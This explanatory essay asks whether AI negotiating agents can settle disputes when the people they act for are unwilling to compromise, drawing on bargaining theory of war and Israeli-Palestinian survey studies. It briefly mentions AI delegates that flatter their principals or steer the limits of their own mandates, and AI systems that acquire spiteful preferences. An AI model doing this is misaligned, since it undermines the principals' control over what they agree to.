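# Human willingness to compromise as a limit on what AI can coordinate

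## Where does human consent enter when AI agents negotiate?

In a negotiation, parties who want different things but need something from one another try to agree on terms. Governments negotiate over borders and tariffs, unions over pay, and armed groups over ceasefires. When much is at stake, the negotiators usually act for somebody else, as a diplomat does for a government or a lawyer for a client. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have begun to help these representatives read, translate and draft. Some researchers expect AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, to take over much of the bargaining too, but somebody will still have to accept the terms, however good the agents become.

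A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts and whose approval an agreement needs. It may be one house seller or a whole cabinet. An intent-aligned AI tries to do what its principal wants. Because the definition covers only what the system is trying to do, an intent-aligned agent can bargain badly, and one that works for a government bent on conquest will help with the conquest. Authorization is the principal's decision to accept terms that an agent or a mediator has found.

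*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, a set of designs from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes roughly the following hopeful case for AI negotiation. Many trades that would benefit everyone never happen, and destructive conflicts consume resources that both sides could have kept. Much of the trouble is a lack of capacity and trust, because negotiators cannot read everything or try every package of terms, and they dare not reveal what they would really accept. Capable agents can do the reading and searching, while a system that both sides trust can receive confidential information without passing it on and later check whether each side keeps its word. If every party has a loyal agent of this kind, the agents should find a deal whenever one exists that both sides prefer to no agreement (the set of such deals is the bargaining range),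 and each principal will have its own reasons to say yes. Much of the argument's appeal is that nobody has to become kinder or more trusting for this to work.

### One negotiation, step by step

Forethought's design for automated negotiation gives each party an AI delegate, places a neutral AI mediator between the delegates, and sends the resulting proposal back to the parties. Suppose two states share a river. The upstream state wants to fill a new dam, the downstream state fears its farms will lack water in the dry months, and each appoints a delegate.

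To learn what its principal wants, each AI delegate reads the treaties, flow records and ministers' speeches, then asks the principal about whatever they leave unclear. Later in the talks, it asks again when a matter is important enough and it cannot confidently predict the principal's view. The reading is quick, but people take time to answer, and sometimes they don't yet know what they want. A minister who has never had to choose between a guaranteed summer flow and cheap electricity must form a preference before anyone can represent it. This is harder when the principal is a government, because its farm and energy ministries will answer differently. At a February 2026 session transcribed in Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026), Charlie Posniak, a research fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, listed assembling a coherent set of preferences among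 the open technical challenges.

AI should save the most time in searching for terms. The mediator can combine filling schedules, electricity sales, compensation and drought clauses into far more packages than two delegations could discuss, and propose those that both sides are likely to like. Human negotiators rarely work through all their options, even when their position is so weak that they need every one. The AI can search without waiting for anyone, but the results can only be as good as the preferences the principals supplied.

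Private information is harder to handle. In Forethought's design, a trusted third party runs the mediator, or cryptography and open code replace that trust when the stakes are higher. Each side can then confide in the mediator without informing the other, but each still has an incentive to bluff. Suppose the upstream state would accept as little as $60 million to slow the filling of its dam, and the downstream state would pay up to $100 million. A mediator that splits the difference sets the price at $80 million. If the downstream state claims that it can pay only $70 million, the price falls to $65 million and the lie saves it $15 million. But if the upstream state's true minimum were $75 million, the same lie would destroy a deal worth $25 million to the two sides together. Forethought concedes that impossibility theorems imply lying will sometimes benefit a party unless the mediator gives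 up many good deals. It hopes for a system in which lying rarely helps, or in which parties cannot easily tell when it would, but each principal would still choose how candid to be.

Verification, too, places machine work inside a human decision. Forethought describe an AI auditor that two organisations hire together and give an agreed list of questions. The auditor examines one side's confidential records, asks for anything that seems missing, and tells both sides what it concluded and how confident it is that nobody distorted the evidence. Its operators then delete the data. The upstream state could use such an auditor to prove how much water it released without disclosing the rest of its grid records. Forethought consider this technically difficult and suggest legal and financial audits as early uses. Even if the technology matured, governments would have to agree to the inspection and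 decide how much remaining doubt to accept.

The next stage is authorization. The agents return with a proposal and an account of why a better one would be hard to get, and the process stops until their principals decide. Negotiating faster does not shorten this wait, so agents that work out a treaty in an afternoon may still wait a year for a minister's decision. They can answer questions and redraft clauses, but if the principals refuse, an intent-aligned agent has to treat the refusal as its instruction.

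The hopeful argument is weakest here. Agents may well find any deal that both principals prefer to no agreement, but such a deal may not exist. If one principal wants nothing that the other could accept, even perfect agents can do no more than discover this quickly. A principal may also reject a deal that fits every preference it stated, because it realizes on reading the text that it left something out.

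Negotiations pause more often when they require ratification, the approval a negotiator needs at home before an agreement holds. At the February session, Slavina Ancheva, a student fellow at the Belfer Center, described how Carme Artigas, one of the chief negotiators of the EU's AI Act, negotiated with seven counterparts on behalf of 27 countries that expected the outcome she had promised. AI could speed up the consultation, though a parliament would still have to vote. Forethought sketch a facilitator that interviews between 3 and 300 people privately, presents a summary and revises its proposal as they approve or complain.

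Compliance then continues for years, and some of it can happen without fresh consent. Forethought, for example, imagines AI adjudicators whose rulings automatically release money from escrow, an account that neither side controls. This works better for money than for water, because the dam's gates open in a dry August only if the upstream government in power at the time still wants its engineers to open them.

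### The tools diplomats have now

Forethought says that the security needed for high-stakes automated negotiation is not possible today. It also says that aligning a system with a principal's best interests is an unsolved problem when flattery would please the principal more. The tools diplomats used in 2025 and 2026 mostly correspond to the early steps of the river negotiation.

The largest deployment with public figures is StateChat, the US State Department's internal chatbot. It had more than 62,000 users by June 2026 and reached 98% of American diplomatic posts, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept. Releases GenAI Playbook*. In a department survey summarised in IBTimes UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook*, 90% of regular users reported saving time. Among those who saved none, a common complaint was that checking the output took longer than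 doing the task by hand. The department plans to add agents that work without prompting, but in its example a diplomat drafts a cable while one agent flags the relevant guidance and another looks up related cables. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built a searchable "second brain" from speeches and transcripts. He believes a minister can delegate work but not responsibility, according to Investor.bg's *АІ може да анализира кризи, но не можа да договаря мир*, a Bulgarian version of a Bloomberg column.

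AI also helps negotiators consider more people's views. Gabriela Ramos, who led UNESCO's negotiation of a recommendation on AI ethics among 193 countries, recalled at the February session that her team used AI to integrate 55,000 public comments. She lacked a record of each country's traditional position. In Libya in late 2020, according to the same Bloomberg column, the UN gathered the opinions of thousands of citizens through Remesh, a platform that ran on ordinary mobile phones and supported local dialects. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) describes a more recent case from climate work in Bonn. Its praise for the tool's effect on outcomes comes from a manager at OpenAI, whose models the tool runs on, so that praise is weak evidence.

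Work on strategy and terms is less mature. The Belfer Center's project, first called Move37 and now Computational Statecraft, divides negotiation into research, analysis, strategizing and execution, and its researchers want to combine language models with older methods such as game theory. Posniak gave three reasons for not simply asking a chatbot: nobody can reliably verify its fluent answers about world politics; its workings are opaque, while governments must be able to explain why a recommendation shaped a treaty; and relying on it alone would neglect some 80 years of work on modelling strategic choices under uncertainty. He added that "human authority has to remain central". The Belfer Center (2026) held a briefing in April that included a demonstration of the team's product work, but on the *Computational Statecraft* page the staff still describe the project's frameworks, tools and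 guidelines as under development.

Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, are at a similar stage. CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* explored possible settlements of the war in Ukraine as a research exercise, with no mandate from either side. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by CSIS researchers Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, draws on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts. It recommends starting with one narrow pilot, a tool for simulating scenarios, and leaving political judgement and trust building to people. The AI Negotiation Forum, a network of practitioners and researchers, was still surveying negotiators in October and November 2026 about how AI enters their work.

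Performance data suggest the same division of labour. Slides for a panel at UNCITRAL (2026), the UN's commission on international trade law, report that the best AI tool scored 94.8% at answering questions about documents, against 70.1% for lawyers. Lawyers did better at marking up contracts, by 79.7% to 65.0%. These scores come from an early 2025 legal benchmark, and current models would probably narrow or close the gap in marking up contracts. The speaker rated the evidence on strategic tasks as mixed and on interpersonal tasks as unfavourable to AI.

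### Consent in advance

A principal can also consent before any terms exist by giving the delegate a mandate to settle within limits. Human negotiators already work this way. An AI delegate with such a mandate could close a deal in seconds and report it afterwards.

Consenting in advance saves people attention on small matters. Forethought proposes the office thermostat as a trial case. An employee who tells her delegate to accept anything from 20 to 22 degrees never needs to think about it again. One mandate could cover thousands of purchases too minor to be worth a person's attention.

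In the river negotiation, by contrast, the downstream cabinet has to write down the smallest summer flow it would accept before its delegate can settle anything, and writing that number is the concession. Ministers who were unwilling to sign a treaty for 85% of the present flow will not find it much easier to put 85% in an instruction that may leak. If they write 95%, and the upstream state will guarantee no more than 90%, the delegate will report that there is no deal. The cabinet now makes its decision at the start of the process instead of the end, but it is still reluctant to compromise.

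Ministers who set an AI agent's mandate before negotiations choose a general limit without an adversary's text in front of them. Some may find that easier, though they also know less at that stage. A cabinet might accept 80% of the water in return for cheap electricity, but a mandate with a separate minimum for each issue would exclude that bargain. To allow it, ministers would have to decide beforehand how they would trade every issue against every other, which is most of the work of authorizing a treaty.

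Arbitration clauses take advance consent further, since the parties accept a ruling before anyone knows what it will be. Forethought's version lets them send future disputes to an AI adjudicator, with appeals to human auditors and finally to the courts. Forethought expects people to want to be highly confident that the adjudicator is impartial before they bind themselves over anything that matters. A court may hold a company to a clause it regrets, but a government can usually recall its delegate or stop complying, and often no court can compel it.

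An AI delegate may also influence the limits in its own mandate. By the time the cabinet settles on a number, its members may have spent days with a delegate that chose which questions to ask and estimated the consequences of refusing a deal. In TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks*, Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential envoy, gave the example of a negotiator showing an AI a draft agreement and asking how it could "better reflect Russia's stance". Gândul's *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială* pointed out that he did not say whether he had done this in the talks over Ukraine. His prompt takes the Russian position as given and asks for stronger arguments for it. But AI advice might also change what principals want. Another official might begin the same conversation insisting on 95% of the water and end it willing to take 85%, or end it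 with better reasons for 95%.

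## Why do parties fail to agree, and which causes can AI remove?

Whether AI can fix a failed negotiation depends on why it failed. Political scientists have studied this question most closely for war. Wars destroy things that both sides want, so both could in principle do better by agreeing beforehand on roughly the result a war would bring. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, report that widely used textbooks now treat war as a failure of bargaining, whereas older accounts looked for a state's motive for fighting.

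### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100 units. If they fought, A would win all of it with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the war would cost each side 10 units. A's expected value from fighting is 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, and B's is 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. A therefore prefers any share above 50 to war, and B prefers any deal that gives A less than 70, because B then keeps more than 30. Both sides do better than war with any deal that gives A between 50 and 70. This bargaining range is 20 units wide, which is the sum of the two sides' costs of war.

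The political scientist Fearon (1995) derived the general form in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. The range runs from A's chance of winning minus A's cost to A's chance of winning plus B's cost. If A's chance rises to 0.9, the range moves to between 80 and 100 but stays 20 wide. Greater military strength therefore gets a party a better deal without changing how much room there is for one, which depends on the costs of war.

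Fearon needs only a few assumptions. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither leader can prefer an even chance of everything to a certain half, though Fearon allows that Hitler may have. The stakes must be divisible, and war must cost each side something. He measures this cost relative to the value of the stakes, so a state that cares little about them has a high cost of war even if few of its soldiers would die.

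If there is a range of deals that both sides would prefer to war, anyone explaining the war has to show why they didn't reach one. Reasons of this kind are called rationalist causes. Fearon found private information and untrustworthy promises convincing as causes, but was doubtful about indivisible stakes.

### Private information

Each side knows things that the other does not, such as how well its army fights and how many casualties its public would tolerate. This private information can keep the sides from seeing that a range of acceptable deals exists. If B thinks its chance of winning is 0.7 while A still thinks its own is 0.6, B expects 60 from war and A expects 50, and no division of 100 satisfies them both.

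War can also happen when the two sides agree on the odds of winning. Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that war would cost B 10 and a 20% chance that it would cost B only 2, because B's government may care about the territory more than it admits. If the cost is only 2, B would let A have no more than 62. A can safely demand 62. If it demands 70 instead, it has an 80% chance of getting 70 and a 20% chance of a war worth 50 to it, for an average of 66. A rational A therefore demands 70 and runs a 20% risk of a war that both sides would rather avoid.

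Fearon points out that ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, because the two sides could ask each other. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect. Three days earlier the German secretary of state had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia would have issued the same warning even if it meant to back down. To convince an adversary, a state has to do something a bluffer would not dare, such as mobilizing its army, but such steps can themselves cause the war.

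AI could help most where the hidden facts exist in records. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about these improvements, and Japan could not explain its plan of attack without ruining it. An AI auditor like the one Forethought proposes could in principle have read the Japanese files and told the Russians only that their odds were much worse than they thought.

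Even so, Japan would have had to show its war plan to an outsider just before using it, and the Tsar would have had to believe the outsider. Some relevant facts are not in any file. A cabinet's members may not themselves know how long they will put up with losses. A mediator that keeps A's disclosures secret still cannot hide from other states that A gave up land. This matters because, as Fearon notes, leaders sometimes fight so that future adversaries will not think them easy to push around. He mentions American intervention in Korea and Vietnam as wars that some people explain in this way.

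AI may do better with honest disagreement. Two general staffs with identical data can reach different conclusions because war is complicated. Fearon attributes such disagreements to limits on human reasoning, not to private information. A forecasting model that both staffs had tested and trusted could bring their estimates closer together without either revealing secrets.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

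Two states can know everything about each other and still fight, because no court can make them keep their word. Suppose A is growing quickly and will soon be much more likely to win a war. B might accept a fair division today, but it expects a stronger A to demand more next year, and A cannot guarantee that it won't. Even if A gives B all of this year's benefits, they may be worth less to B than what it could win by fighting while it is still strong. In Fearon's account, B fears the peace it will have to accept later more than it fears an attack.

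Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that whether a shift in power leads to war depends on how large and how fast it is. For example, if war destroys a fifth of the value at stake, a patient B will attack now when A's chance of winning is about to jump by more than 25 percentage points. Powell found the same mechanism in disputes over territory that itself confers military strength, such as the Golan Heights. Similarly, in the river negotiation, the upstream state can threaten to hold back water once its reservoir is full, so the downstream state can't fully rely on its promise not to.

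Surprise attacks work in the same way. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first, but only 0.45 if B did. A then needs at least 65 to refrain from attacking. B, whose chance is 0.55 when it strikes first, needs at least 45, so A can have no more than 55. Both sides would still prefer some deals to war, but neither can trust the other to keep them. If better monitoring gave each side enough warning to change A's chances to 0.65 when it struck first and 0.55 when B did, A would need at least 55 and could have up to 65, so stable deals would be possible again. AI that continuously analyzes satellite images and troop movements could plausibly provide some of this warning.

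Monitoring could also make peace cheaper. Powell describes a state that can deter its adversary but attacks anyway, because paying for deterrence forever would cost more than one war. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. If inspectors could reliably verify that both sides had cut their forces, each would have less reason to start a war to escape the expense of deterrence.

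However, a monitor can only detect a breach, and somebody else has to punish it. When a rising state wants better terms, there may be nothing to detect, since it can openly announce that circumstances have changed. Fearon suggests that such a state can sometimes keep the peace by giving away part of its new strength, as the European powers did when they compensated one another for territorial gains. AI could verify such a transfer, but the rising state's leaders would have to agree to make their state weaker than it needs to be.

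The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between advanced AI systems, has considered a more radical solution. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton suggests that artificial general intelligences (AI systems with broad abilities at or above the human level) might let an adversary inspect copies of themselves, or might jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton doubts that early systems would manage this, partly because an AI that stopped to make itself more transparent could fall behind its rivals.

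Clifton also warns that stronger commitments can make conflict more likely. They make threats more credible, so some actors will threaten more often. And if A binds itself to accept nothing below 65 while B binds itself to concede nothing above 55, each hoping the other has stayed flexible, they will fight even though both would prefer any deal between 50 and 70. His partial remedy is conditional commitment, in which both sides agree in advance to bargain again if their first commitments clash.

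### Stakes that nobody can divide

Some things seem impossible to share, such as the Spanish throne. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over which prince should take it. Fearon accepts that indivisible stakes could in theory leave no deal that both sides prefer to war, but he finds this explanation unpersuasive in practice. States can link one dispute to another or pay each other, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. They can also take turns or draw lots, as some Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts.

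Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Suppose the 100 units in dispute are a single shrine. War is a kind of lottery that A wins with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 units by fighting. If they drew lots with the same odds instead, A would expect 60 rather than 50 and B would expect 40 rather than 30, so both should prefer the draw. But if A loses the draw, it has nothing, while war still offers it an expected 50, so A has reason to fight unless something binds it to accept the result.

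An AI mediator could propose side payments, price them and run a draw that neither side could rig. It would be less useful for making the loser of the draw give up their claim. A lack of ideas probably wasn't the obstacle in the 1870 dispute over the Spanish throne either. Fearon remarks that nobody seems to have proposed that the candidates alternate on the throne, and that the scheme would have broken too many conventions to be workable at home. An AI could have quickly suggested the option, but that would not have made it more acceptable. Lake and Wan connect apparent indivisibility with religious and nationalist attachments to territory, which are facts about what people want rather than about the land.

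### When a decision-maker does not want the deal

The argument so far has assumed that both sides would prefer a good enough deal to a war. Fearon mentions an exception in passing, which is that states might enjoy fighting "for its own sake". This is one example of a preference-based obstacle, meaning any reason why a decision-maker wants none of the deals the other side would accept.

Suppose A's president values not conceding at 25 units. A deal that gives A 65 units is then worth only 40 to her, while war is still worth 50. She needs at least 75, but B will not let A have more than 70, so an AI cannot find a deal they would both accept, however many packages it searches.

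In Fearon's terms, war has a negative cost for A. It costs A 10 units but spares the president a concession that she would give up 25 units to avoid, so her net cost is −15. Adding B's cost of 10 gives a bargaining range with a width of −5, so no settlement is acceptable to both sides. Powell's lottery fails for the same reason. If she objects to settling at all, a draw that gives A an average of 60 is worth only 35 to her, and she would still rather fight. Powell's proof that some agreement always beats war applies to states that care only about who gets what, not to leaders who also care whether they got it by compromise.

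A milder preference can also prevent a deal. If the president values not conceding at 15, she needs 65 and the range shrinks to between 65 and 70. A can still settle with the more flexible B, but not with the tougher one, who will go no higher than 62. If she had cared less about not conceding, A could have settled with either version of B. Leaders' private gains from a conflict can narrow the range in the same way, and some people hold values that they refuse to trade for anything.

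Clifton calls such wants conflict-prone preferences. The extreme cases are pure spite, where a party counts the other side's loss as a gain, and unforgivingness, where a party would rather punish the other side forever than accept any settlement but its own. He thinks these extremes are unlikely and worries more about milder versions, which shrink the range and so make every rationalist cause more dangerous. In the example, if A counts each unit that B loses as half a unit gained, A's minimum rises from 50 to about 57. If A counts it as a full unit gained, the minimum rises to 60. If B feels the same about A, B's limit falls from 70 to 60, and the range shrinks to a single point even though war would still cost each of them 10.

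More openness and stronger promises cannot fix this, because they only help parties reach a deal that both already prefer to war. Clifton was writing about AI systems, which might acquire such preferences if developers trained them to beat rivals, or if they learned from people who act more aggressively than they themselves would endorse on reflection. His reasoning applies equally to a human cabinet, although engineers cannot train a cabinet differently as they can an AI.

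### Could growth pay for compromise?

The hopeful reply is that AI could increase the total that the parties have to share. Suppose an agreement between A and B would let them build and trade in ways that raise the total from 100 to 120. War is still worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so B will now accept any deal that leaves A below 90, and the range of possible shares for A grows to between 50 and 90. Even the president who needs 75 can now reach a deal without becoming less proud. For example, a division of 80 to A and 40 to B leaves both sides better off than fighting.

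This is partly right. If AI brings very rapid growth, and that growth depends on chips, power stations and trade that a war would interrupt, peace could become far more valuable than it is today. But the extra 20 units help only because they depend on the agreement. Suppose instead that growth raises the total to 120 whether or not the two sides settle, and that the winner of a war takes all of it. A now expects 62 from fighting and B expects 38, so the range runs from 62 to 82, which is as wide as before. The president needs 87, so there is still no deal.

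The reply also fails when the dislike of conceding is too large. With the total at 120, any value above 40 rules out an agreement. The dislike may also grow with wealth, because a rich country can better afford to turn down money for the sake of pride. Growth also helps less if the two sides care about their position relative to each other as well as their own share. If they care only about relative position, the extra 20 units make no difference, because any standing one side gains is lost by the other.

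If the growth mostly strengthens A, it recreates the commitment problem, and B may prefer to fight before A's new industries give it a better army. The gains might also go to citizens while the president bears the humiliation, in which case the national total is a poor guide to what she will sign. The optimistic argument is therefore strongest for disputes in which peace itself produces most of the new wealth, the gains reach both sides quickly, and the people who decide dislike compromise only moderately. If a leader dislikes it very strongly, growth may increase what she gives up by refusing without changing her decision.

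### Loyal agents with opposed principals

Loyal agents do not solve this problem either. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, modelled several principals who each hand their decisions to their own AI agent. They separately scored how closely each agent's preferences match its principal's, how competently each agent pursues its preferences, how similar the parties' preferences are, and how well the agents work together.

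Their running example has two self-driving cars that each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a coast road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers that value by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coast. Suppose each car's goals exactly match its passenger's. The motorway is the better choice whatever the other car does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars cooperated and one took the coast road, the passengers would get 6 and 2, which raises the average from 3 to 4. Better cooperation could not raise it to 6, because both passengers want the motorway to themselves.

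In general, perfectly loyal and competent agents can still lose their principals almost everything if they cannot cooperate, even when the principals' preferences are nearly identical. If the agents also cooperate perfectly, they reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, in which no principal could do better without another doing worse. The remaining gap between the best achievable result and one in which every principal gets a favourite outcome has an upper limit that falls to zero as the principals' preferences become the same. When Sourbut and colleagues simulated random games, the similarity of the principals' preferences limited their welfare even under otherwise ideal conditions.

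Pareto-optimality does not rule out war. For A, the president who values not conceding at 25, war is worth 50, and for B it is worth 30. A deal that gives A 70 units is worth 45 to her and 30 to B, and no other deal gives both of them as much as war does. War is therefore Pareto-optimal, and its total value of 80 is higher than the 75 from any settlement. Loyal, skilled and perfectly cooperative agents could take their principals to war without violating the theorem's conditions.

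The model also leaves out authorization. Its principals delegate completely and cannot act themselves, so none of them can refuse to sign the final agreement. Real governments can refuse, which lets them stop a bad agreement but also gives a reluctant leader one more chance to reject a good one.

### Telling the causes apart from outside

An outsider sees only offers and refusals, so cannot tell why a president turns down 65. Perhaps she needs 75, perhaps she would accept 55 but is holding out for more, or perhaps she would gladly take 65 if she trusted B to honour the deal. Leaders' stated reasons are poor evidence. Claiming an immovable principle is a good way to get better terms, and a leader who does not want peace may find it more respectable to say that the enemy always cheats. Lake and Wan add that if the adversaries cannot learn each other's private information, scholars and policymakers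 cannot be expected to know it either.

Scholars who assume that a bargaining range always exists can be misled about why parties fail to agree. They will look for secrets and distrust, and will nearly always find some, because adversaries always have secrets and seldom trust each other. The older habit of explaining wars by motives could mislead in the opposite direction. Lake and Wan observe that states could be clearly identified as "greedy" only in retrospect, often through the eyes of the victors.

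Of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten, according to figures Powell takes from later work by Fearon. After a few years of fighting, both sides usually know much about each other's strength and determination, so private information is a weak explanation for wars this long. Powell instead explains them by commitment problems. But wars would last just as long if leaders did not want to compromise, so duration helps to rule out ignorance without showing whether the cause is distrust or unwillingness.

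In the 1930s, Britain and France made larger and larger concessions while they were unsure what Hitler wanted. Powell argues that as Britain became more confident about Hitler's aims, it became less willing to satisfy them. If uncertainty had been the main obstacle, learning more should have made a settlement easier. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". A perfect mediator would have helped Britain reach this conclusion sooner. It is hard to tell from the refusals alone whether the deeper obstacle was that each concession made Germany stronger or that Hitler wanted conquest more than any settlement. Both were probably at work.

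In principle, an investigator could separate the causes by changing one condition at a time. If the president signs once a trusted outsider guarantees the terms, distrust was the obstacle. If she knows B's offer is sincere, has a reliable guarantee and still refuses a generous share, her preferences are probably the obstacle. Real disputes rarely allow this test, because few guarantees are beyond doubt and several conditions usually change at once.

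AI might improve the diagnosis, but not through observation alone. Sourbut and colleagues found it far easier to estimate how similar the players' preferences were than how capable the players were, but they gave their method the true payoffs for each outcome it observed, which leaders conceal. Clifton notes that inferring preferences is especially hard when a person's choices also depend on beliefs about an opponent and on biases that arise in conflict. An AI delegate has an advantage over an outsider because it can ask its own principal in private whether she would sign if the other side could not cheat. If she knows the answer, she may give it more candidly than she would to a journalist or an enemy. Anyone without that access has to rely on past disputes, and the most informative are those in which both sides already knew the terms on offer.

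## Have parties refused deals whose terms were already known?

Israelis and Palestinians received detailed peace terms from President Clinton in December 2000. Cypriots voted on a complete draft settlement in April 2004, and Colombians voted on a signed accord in October 2016. None of the three proposals took effect as written, though Colombia approved a revised version within two months. These refusals are a better test of whether parties will authorize a deal than disputes in which nobody found one, because the terms already existed. However, some of the terms were less clear than they looked.

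### Deals that two peoples preferred to the status quo

Researchers can also use surveys to look for acceptable terms that no negotiator has proposed. Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, surveyed representative samples of 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis between March and May 2022. They defined 2⁸ = 256 possible peace deals by either keeping the status quo or making one specified change on each of eight issues.

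| Issue | Status quo in 2022 | Proposed change | Changed in the best joint deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlements | Building continues | Freeze, with evacuation inside the West Bank; those next to the 1967 line join Israel | No |
| Recognition | Palestinians do not recognize Israel as the Jewish nation-state | They do | Yes |
| Statehood | Civil and military jurisdiction as today | Independent Palestinian state with equal land swaps and no Israeli military presence | No |
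| Movement | Permits for workers and vehicles | Free movement for people, vehicles and goods | Yes |
| Holy sites | Restricted access | Unrestricted access and worship for anyone | Yes |
| Capitals | Israel's in West and East Jerusalem, the Palestinians' in practice in Ramallah | Both in Jerusalem, divided by neighbourhood, with the Old City undivided | No |
| Prisoners | Current detention and occasional releases | Mutual amnesty for an agreed number | Yes |
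| Water | 71% Israel, 29% Palestinians | 60% Israel, 40% Palestinians | No |

Respondents could not rank all 256 deals, so each ranked eight, printed on cards or shown on a screen. They ranked four first, added the others one at a time, and then placed a ninth card that described the status quo. The researchers varied the eight issues independently, so they could separate how much people cared about water, for example, from how much they cared about prisoners.

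From these rankings they estimated what each change was worth to Israelis and to Palestinians, with the status quo at zero. A deal's value is the sum of the values of its changes. They assumed that people usually, but not always, rank a more valuable deal higher. In their model, the chance that someone puts a deal first is the exponential of its value divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the options, and the same rule then applies to second place among the remaining options. If three options are worth 1, 0 and −1, a person will rank them in that order about 49% of the time. The researchers chose the values that made the collected rankings most probable.

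Fifty-five of the 256 deals scored above zero for both peoples. All 55 include Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, the change Israelis valued most. Palestinians most valued a freeze on settlements. The deal with the highest joint gains combines recognition, free movement, open holy sites and a prisoner release, and leaves the other four issues unchanged. Both peoples also preferred a deal with recognition, free movement and open holy sites to one with recognition, a Palestinian state and a fairer division of water.

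Israelis and Palestinians both rated these deals above the situation in 2022, but many of the deals would not end the conflict. Settlement building and Israeli military control would continue under the best joint deal. Cavatorta and colleagues compare this deal to a confederation, but it lacks the second independent state that a confederation normally has.

The estimates are also averages, so a deal can count as acceptable even if most people would rather keep the status quo. If six people out of ten value a deal at −1 and the other four value it at +3, the average is +0.6. King's College London announced the 55 deals as preferable for a majority on both sides, which the method cannot establish. The respondents ranked at most 64 different deals (eight sets of eight), and the researchers calculated the value of the rest by adding up the parts. That works only if the value people place on each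 part doesn't depend on the others. The model therefore fits poorly for a Palestinian who would accept recognition only in exchange for a state.

Even so, the rankings show that many people were willing to compromise. Among Palestinians, 95% ranked at least one of the eight deals above the status quo, as did 75% of Israelis. The other 25% of Israelis ranked the status quo first, while 17% of Israelis ranked it last. Arab citizens of Israel made up 56% of those who ranked it last but only 19% of the sample, so the Israeli average hides a sharp division.

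Only 23 deals were acceptable both to Palestinians and to Israelis who had experienced violence, either as victims or through someone they knew, compared with 99 for Palestinians and other Israelis (the paper's conclusion gives 29 instead of 23). Israelis with this experience were six times as averse to freezing settlements as other Israelis, and twice as averse to sharing Jerusalem. The differences persisted after the researchers controlled for age, sex and district, though people who have suffered violence may differ in ways that the survey did not record. The Palestinian questionnaire had no room for questions about exposure to violence, but Palestinians in Gaza, where casualties had been far more common, had about as many acceptable deals as those in the West Bank (56 against 53).

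Cavatorta and colleagues collected these data before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and the war in Gaza, and they say they cannot tell how preferences have changed since. Later polls suggest that the range has probably shrunk. In Pew Research Center's *Views of the potential for lasting peace* (2025), 21% of Israelis thought that Israel and a Palestinian state could coexist peacefully, down from 50% in 2013. Tel Aviv University (2024) reported that 44% of Palestinians and 34% of Israeli Jews supported neither a two-state solution nor either of the poll's two alternatives.

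### Why RAND found no overlap

RAND, an American research organisation, had looked for common ground three years earlier and found none. In July 2018 and May 2019, its researchers held four-hour discussions with 273 people in 33 groups of Israeli Jews, Israeli Arabs, West Bank Palestinians and Gazans. Participants ranked five options before and after discussing them: two states, one state, a confederation, Israeli annexation of part of the West Bank, and the status quo.

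According to RAND's press release, *Israelis unwilling to risk two-state solution, says new report* (2021), the Israelis preferred the status quo, and the Palestinians would accept two states only on terms that Israel would find very hard to accept, including a standing army and control of the borders. The Palestinians thought all five options favoured Israel. Daniel Egel, the lead author, said the team had hoped to find areas of overlap, but the data showed the opposite.

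RAND presented whole solutions with familiar names, while Cavatorta and colleagues avoided terms such as "two-state solution" because people understand their details differently. None of RAND's options matched the deal that scored best in 2022, which changes daily life and leaves most of the political questions as they are. In The Media Line's *RAND Israeli-Palestinian Study Sees Cool Response to Conflict Alternatives*, RAND co-author C. Ross Anthony said that participants had ranked economic benefits below many other concerns and that their strongest wish was for separation, which fits poorly with free movement between Israel and the West Bank.

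The studies also treated trust differently. The cards in the 2022 survey described each change as a fact, so respondents ranked a world in which prisoners had been released and checkpoints had gone. RAND's participants had four hours to question whether such changes would happen. The Israeli Jews among them distrusted the Palestinians' aims and thought none of the alternatives was feasible, and the Palestinians wanted international guarantees of their own security. If trust is the main reason the results differed, Israelis and Palestinians may want some of the same deals but not believe they would get them, which is the commitment problem again. The evidence is only suggestive, because the studies also differed in their dates, samples and ways of combining opinions.

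Few of RAND's participants understood the alternatives at the start, and some changed their minds after a short briefing. In RAND's *Voices From the Middle East* (2021), co-author Shira Efron mentions Israeli Jews who did not know how the West Bank is divided and Palestinians who did not know that their leaders had once agreed to a demilitarized state. An AI system could brief millions of people at little cost. But RAND's participants found no option that both sides accepted, even after the briefing.

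### A survey cannot sign

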